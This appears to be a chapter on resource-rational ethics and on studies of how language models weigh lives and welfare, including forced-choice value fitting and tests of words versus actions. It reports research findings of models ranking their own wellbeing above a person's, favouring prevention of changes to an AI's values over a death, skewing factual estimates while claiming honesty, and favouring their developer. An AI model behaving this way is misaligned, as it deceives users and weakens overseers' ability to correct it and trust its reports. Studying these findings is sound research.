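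A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so at least one of them is bounded optimal. Finding it is hard, because even one kilobyte can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different strings of bits, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. The designers also have to decide when to stop looking for a better program. The regress ends for the machine only because its designers stopped searching at some point, probably without proving that it was the right time to stop.

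Russell and Subramanian also defined a less demanding goal. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine, at least for sufficiently complex problems. This goal can be met even when the deadline is unknown. Suppose Ada might try to stand up at any moment, and the robot has a planner that needs to know in advance how long it can run. The robot can run the planner for one second, then restart it for two, four and eight seconds, always keeping the latest finished plan. If Ada stands up after 14.9 seconds, the eight-second run is unfinished, but the robot has the plan from the four-second run. At any point after the first second, the latest finished run is longer than a quarter of the elapsed time. If longer runs never produce worse plans, a processor four times faster would therefore make up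 for not knowing the deadline.

### Agreement in place of a sum

Psychologists and computer scientists call a strategy "resource-rational" if it makes the best use of limited time and computing power. The idea can be combined with different moral standards. *Bounded Morality*, the 2026 model of the trade-off between breadth and horizon, applies it to promoting welfare. In 2025 Sydney Levine and colleagues applied it to contractualism, the view that right actions are those permitted by terms that everyone affected would accept under suitable conditions.

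Negotiating a real agreement before every decision would take a lot of time and resources, even for an advanced AI system. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that a system should approximate the agreement people would reach, using methods that need little computation when those are accurate enough and more demanding methods when they aren't. The care robot could follow a familiar rule on an ordinary night and work through an imagined negotiation when something unusual happened.

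A contractualist machine can disagree with a welfare-maximising one even when both have unlimited time. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast. Suppose waiting would reduce Jones's welfare by 50 units, and the interruption would reduce the welfare of each of a million viewers by 0.001. The viewers would lose 1,000 units in total, so the welfare-maximising machine would leave Jones where he is. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's, so the contractualist machine would rescue him.

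One simple way to program this is to choose the option with the smallest maximum complaint, where a person's complaint is how much worse the chosen option is for them than their best option. In the care robot's table, the maximum complaint is 9 if the robot attends to Ada, 7 if it attends to Ben and 3 if it calls the nurse, so it calls the nurse, as the welfare rule also requires. The program uses the same numbers as the welfare rule, so it saves no computation, and it still has to compare one person's loss with another's.

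In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben draws on Rawls to derive a different rule. He regards moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of co-operation among self-interested organisms, and argues that the best solution is "maximin", which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. In the motorway case, maximin gives no reason to prefer one death to five if death is the worst outcome either way. A designer can fix this by comparing the second-worst-off people when the worst-off are tied, then the third-worst-off, and so on. Under this version, when six people are in danger, one death is better than five.

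These proposals leave open where the everyday rules should come from. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues that engineers should develop moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work. In a care home, that could mean starting with how good nurses handle two calls at once. Residents and staff can then say whether they accept the robot's rule, which is easier for them to judge than whether it maximises welfare. Their agreement wouldn't prove that the rule is fair to people who weren't asked, such as future residents.

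## Do language models compare options impartially and consistently?

Residents can accept or reject a care robot's rule only if someone can tell them what it is. That is difficult if the robot runs on a language model, because nobody programs a language model with a welfare formula. The model learns to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer. This training may or may not lead it to compare options in a way that resembles impartial calculation, and only tests can show whether it does.

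### Inferring a value function from choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because some models favour a particular label regardless of the outcome it stands for.

They assumed that the value a model gives to an outcome x varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

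P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A program searches for the averages and variances that best fit the model's choices.

Suppose the three outcomes are a child recovering from an illness, a lost dog coming home and the model receiving a kayak. The model picks the child over the dog 84% of the time and the dog over the kayak 69% of the time. If every variance is 1/2, the square root of the sum of any two is 1. Since Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, the child's recovery is worth 1 more than the dog's return, which is worth 0.5 more than the kayak. Setting the kayak at 0 puts the dog at 0.5 and the child at 1.5.

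These values predict that the model will pick the child over the kayak about 93% of the time (Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.93). If it does, a single value function describes all three sets of choices. If it instead picks the kayak 60% of the time, its preferences form a cycle, and no combination of averages and variances can fit them.

A good fit shows that the choices are coherent, but not that they are impartial. An agent that always put itself first would fit perfectly. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every value leaves the predictions unchanged.

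### Unequal lives

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 500 outcomes. The larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest inferred value more than 60% of the time.

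The researchers then worked out how many lives in one country a model would exchange for a life in another. They fitted a curve to the values of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the curves implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one atheist life about ten Christian lives. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model might deny such preferences if asked outright.

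The logarithm makes these exchange rates very sensitive to differences in b. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in their b values. With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of 10, and a difference of 0.35 gives a rate of 2. Small changes in how often a model picks one outcome can therefore produce large changes in the apparent value of a life.

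The curve also departs from the welfare rule even when all the lives are in one country. On a logarithmic scale, going from one life saved to two adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the same values applied to gambles, the model would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 10,000 or one, because ln 100 is halfway between ln 10,000 and ln 1. A welfare-maximising agent would toss the coin, which saves about 5,000 people on average.

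### Do the weights survive a change of wording?

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, changed the punctuation and labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs. The models' values stayed much the same. Critics replied that these were the wrong changes to test.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. When the scale included "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. It again favoured some countries over others on a scale without that option.

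Forcing a choice does not create a hierarchy by itself. A model with no preference could always answer "A", and averaging over both orders of the options would turn those answers into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence that models do express indifference this way. GPT-4o therefore seems to have had a slight leaning that appeared only when it couldn't give a neutral answer. A robot with one dose of medicine and two patients can't answer "no preference" either, but it can toss a coin, an option the forced choice didn't offer.

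The question is also ambiguous because it is about which state of the world the model prefers and does not spell out that choosing to save one group means letting the other die. A model could treat it as a question about which piece of news is better.

The most thorough test of wording is *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which put the same choices to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in five settings. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task beyond the question. Comparing 50 outcomes this way took 122,500 choices per model.

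The models ranked outcomes in a broadly similar order across settings. The rank correlation between settings averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order, and the models consistently put saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above debt. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did not do so for any region in the news, Reddit and no-task settings.

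Rewording affects models' answers much less than changing the task does. In a related test, models were asked to rank countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy. Changing the task significantly altered the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30.

These models therefore give inconsistent verdicts when the same choice is described differently, at least when the options are close. A life is worth the same whether the question comes up in a school essay or a Reddit post. However, a model may be predicting what the writer of such a post would choose, rather than changing its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish these explanations, and either would be a concern for a robot's designers.

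The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies the same method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and ranks people, companies and countries by the models' forced choices. For example, a model must choose which of two countries it would rather see gain influence. An uneven ranking on that choice doesn't show that a model gives lives unequal weight, because an impartial agent could expect one country's influence to do more good than another's.

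### Estimating other people's welfare

A designer could avoid relying on a model's own preferences by using it only to estimate what people want. Suppose a model estimates that Ada would pay £30 a week for a room with a view and £20 for one without. It should then also estimate that she would find the rooms equally attractive if the one without a view were £10 a week cheaper. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) checked models' numerical judgments against each other in this way and found them inconsistent. A robot using such estimates could reach different welfare totals depending on which question it asked the model.

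*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compares five models' estimates of what people in different countries should receive for their time. Impartial estimates can still differ between countries, because the same sum buys more in some than in others, so the analysis measures how far each estimate is from what the country's income would predict. If there were no regional pattern, about half the countries on each continent would be above the prediction. In Oceania, an average of 64.5% were above it, while estimates for Asia and South America were more often below it. Oceania has only about 14 countries, so about nine were above the prediction instead of seven.

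### Total welfare or equal shares?

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to divide goods and money. All except Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, most often used the money in a way that maximised total welfare. Gemini more often made sure that nobody preferred someone else's share, mainly by throwing some of the money away.

Maximising the total is easy in this test. Suppose a radio is worth 6 to Ada and 4 to Ben, and there are 8 units of money to share. If Ada gets the radio, the total is 14 however the model divides the money. If Ada also gets 1 unit and Ben gets 7, each has a share worth 7. If they get 4 units each, Ada's share is worth 10 to her and Ben's is worth 4 to him, and Ben would rather have hers. A model that gives Ada the radio and splits the money evenly out of habit therefore counts as maximising welfare. The researchers suggest that the models'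 behaviour may reflect the larger number of ways to maximise the total.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a model assigns a series of tasks to different recipients in 63 simulated cases. After each task, it receives feedback on how efficient and how equal its decisions have been so far. Efficiency here means return on investment, so a model could score well on this measure by always choosing the most productive recipient. This would maximise welfare only if people's welfare rose in line with what they produced.

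### Doing harm, allowing harm and deciding in groups

People tend to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. The welfare rule judges the two equally because their total welfare is the same. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language models had a stronger omission bias than people. The experiment used only 13 pairs of cases and a few families of models, so it can't show how general the bias is. If it is common, a care robot built on such a model might withhold a risky treatment from Ben even when giving it had the higher expected welfare.

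Models can also change their verdicts after discussing a dilemma with each other. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three. On dilemmas that involved directly harming one person to benefit others, all six models judged the harm more acceptable after discussion.

Groups of people shift in the same direction, but because they become more sensitive to outcomes. In the groups of models, either moral rules had less influence or impartiality had more. Only greater impartiality brings a group closer to the welfare rule. A group that gives less weight to rules without becoming more impartial may accept a harm that does too little good to justify it. In either case, a hospital could get a different answer from three copies of a model than from a single copy.

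### What models say, choose and do

A model may rank honesty above privacy when asked about them in general, choose privacy in a described case, and act differently again when carrying out a task. Its general answers, its choices in described cases and its behaviour during tasks are each weak evidence about the other two.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared what 24 models said they valued with what they chose. Each model ranked 16 values by comparing them in the abstract, and its choices in 3,000 described dilemmas gave a second ranking. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, how closely the two rankings matched varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, because this removed its weakest preferences.

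When the models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, leaving too few decisions for a reliable ranking. A neutral answer may show good judgment, but an agent that has to decide which patient to help must still choose. Reminding a model of its stated ranking didn't reliably make its choices match it, and for the Claude models it made the match worse.

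The choices in those dilemmas were still answers to questions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) instead has models play games that affect their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It uses each model's answers to questions to predict its choice in the last round, when the model has no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself.

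Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They inferred the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, from forced choices. These preferences predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

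| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

A win rate of 50% means no difference, so the models' preferences had no detectable effect on their work. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better entries than a prompt with nothing at stake. A plea for effort did improve the entries, so the models had not already been doing their best. An agent following the welfare rule would have made that effort to save 1,000 people without a plea.

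Models' values can also affect their factual estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million spots and kept revising the figure until it reached 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million. It repeatedly insisted during this process that its estimate was honest.

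This seems to conflict with the writing competition, but the tests differed. In the competition, Zhou and Ackerman mostly compared good outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, and the quality of the work fell when they offered harmful ones. In the bet, the outcomes were a good cause and a bad one, and the model could secure the donation just by changing a number. Clear moral differences may therefore influence what models do, while the finer rankings that produce exchange rates between lives may not. Katarina Slama and colleagues had similarly found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

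Shifting the giraffe estimate looks like crude welfare maximisation, since the donation does good and a wrong number of spots harms hardly anyone. But a model that shifts its estimates this way would lose its users' trust once they found out, like the robot that passes on Ada's secrets.

Betley and colleagues also found partiality. When a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The biases were often small, and the team developed most of its tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse by comparison. In an exploratory experiment with agents, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the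 recipient.

The gap between models' words and actions also matters for animals. In tests by Trhlik and colleagues, outcomes involving animals, such as saving 100 elephants or 100 bees, changed rank between settings more than any other kind. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models often excused practices that severely harm animals, especially farmed ones, or stayed neutral about them. Its experiments suggest that models' moral evaluation needs more work than their ability to recognise discrimination against animals.

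Most tests of language models' concern for animals assess only written answers. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) instead tests models as agents that book trips for a customer who hasn't mentioned animal welfare. A model that would criticise bullfighting if asked may still buy a customer tickets to a bullfight.

### What developers ask their models to do

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published guidance telling its models to maximise welfare. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic does ask the model to weigh costs and benefits, including how likely and severe a harm is and how many people it would affect. The constitution lists people's welfare alongside other values, such as fairness, privacy and the interests of non-human beings that matter morally, but gives no formula for combining them. Anthropic also asks Claude to stay uncertain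 between moral views instead of adopting a fixed theory.

The constitution also forbids some actions regardless of their benefits, such as helping someone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions limit only what Claude itself does, so it can always obey all of them by refusing. The constitution doesn't require Claude to serve everyone equally. If Claude is negotiating for a client, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but it shouldn't represent the other side's interests.

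The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are more restrictive. They tell models to consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the spec's principles, but not to try to benefit humanity directly unless instructed to. OpenAI says it worries that a subtly misaligned AI might pursue its own interpretation of what is good for humanity.

A model that doesn't choose the option with the highest total welfare may therefore be doing what its developer intended. A care home could instruct either company's model to compare options by total welfare, but the model would still be supposed to follow its developer's other rules when they conflicted with the result.
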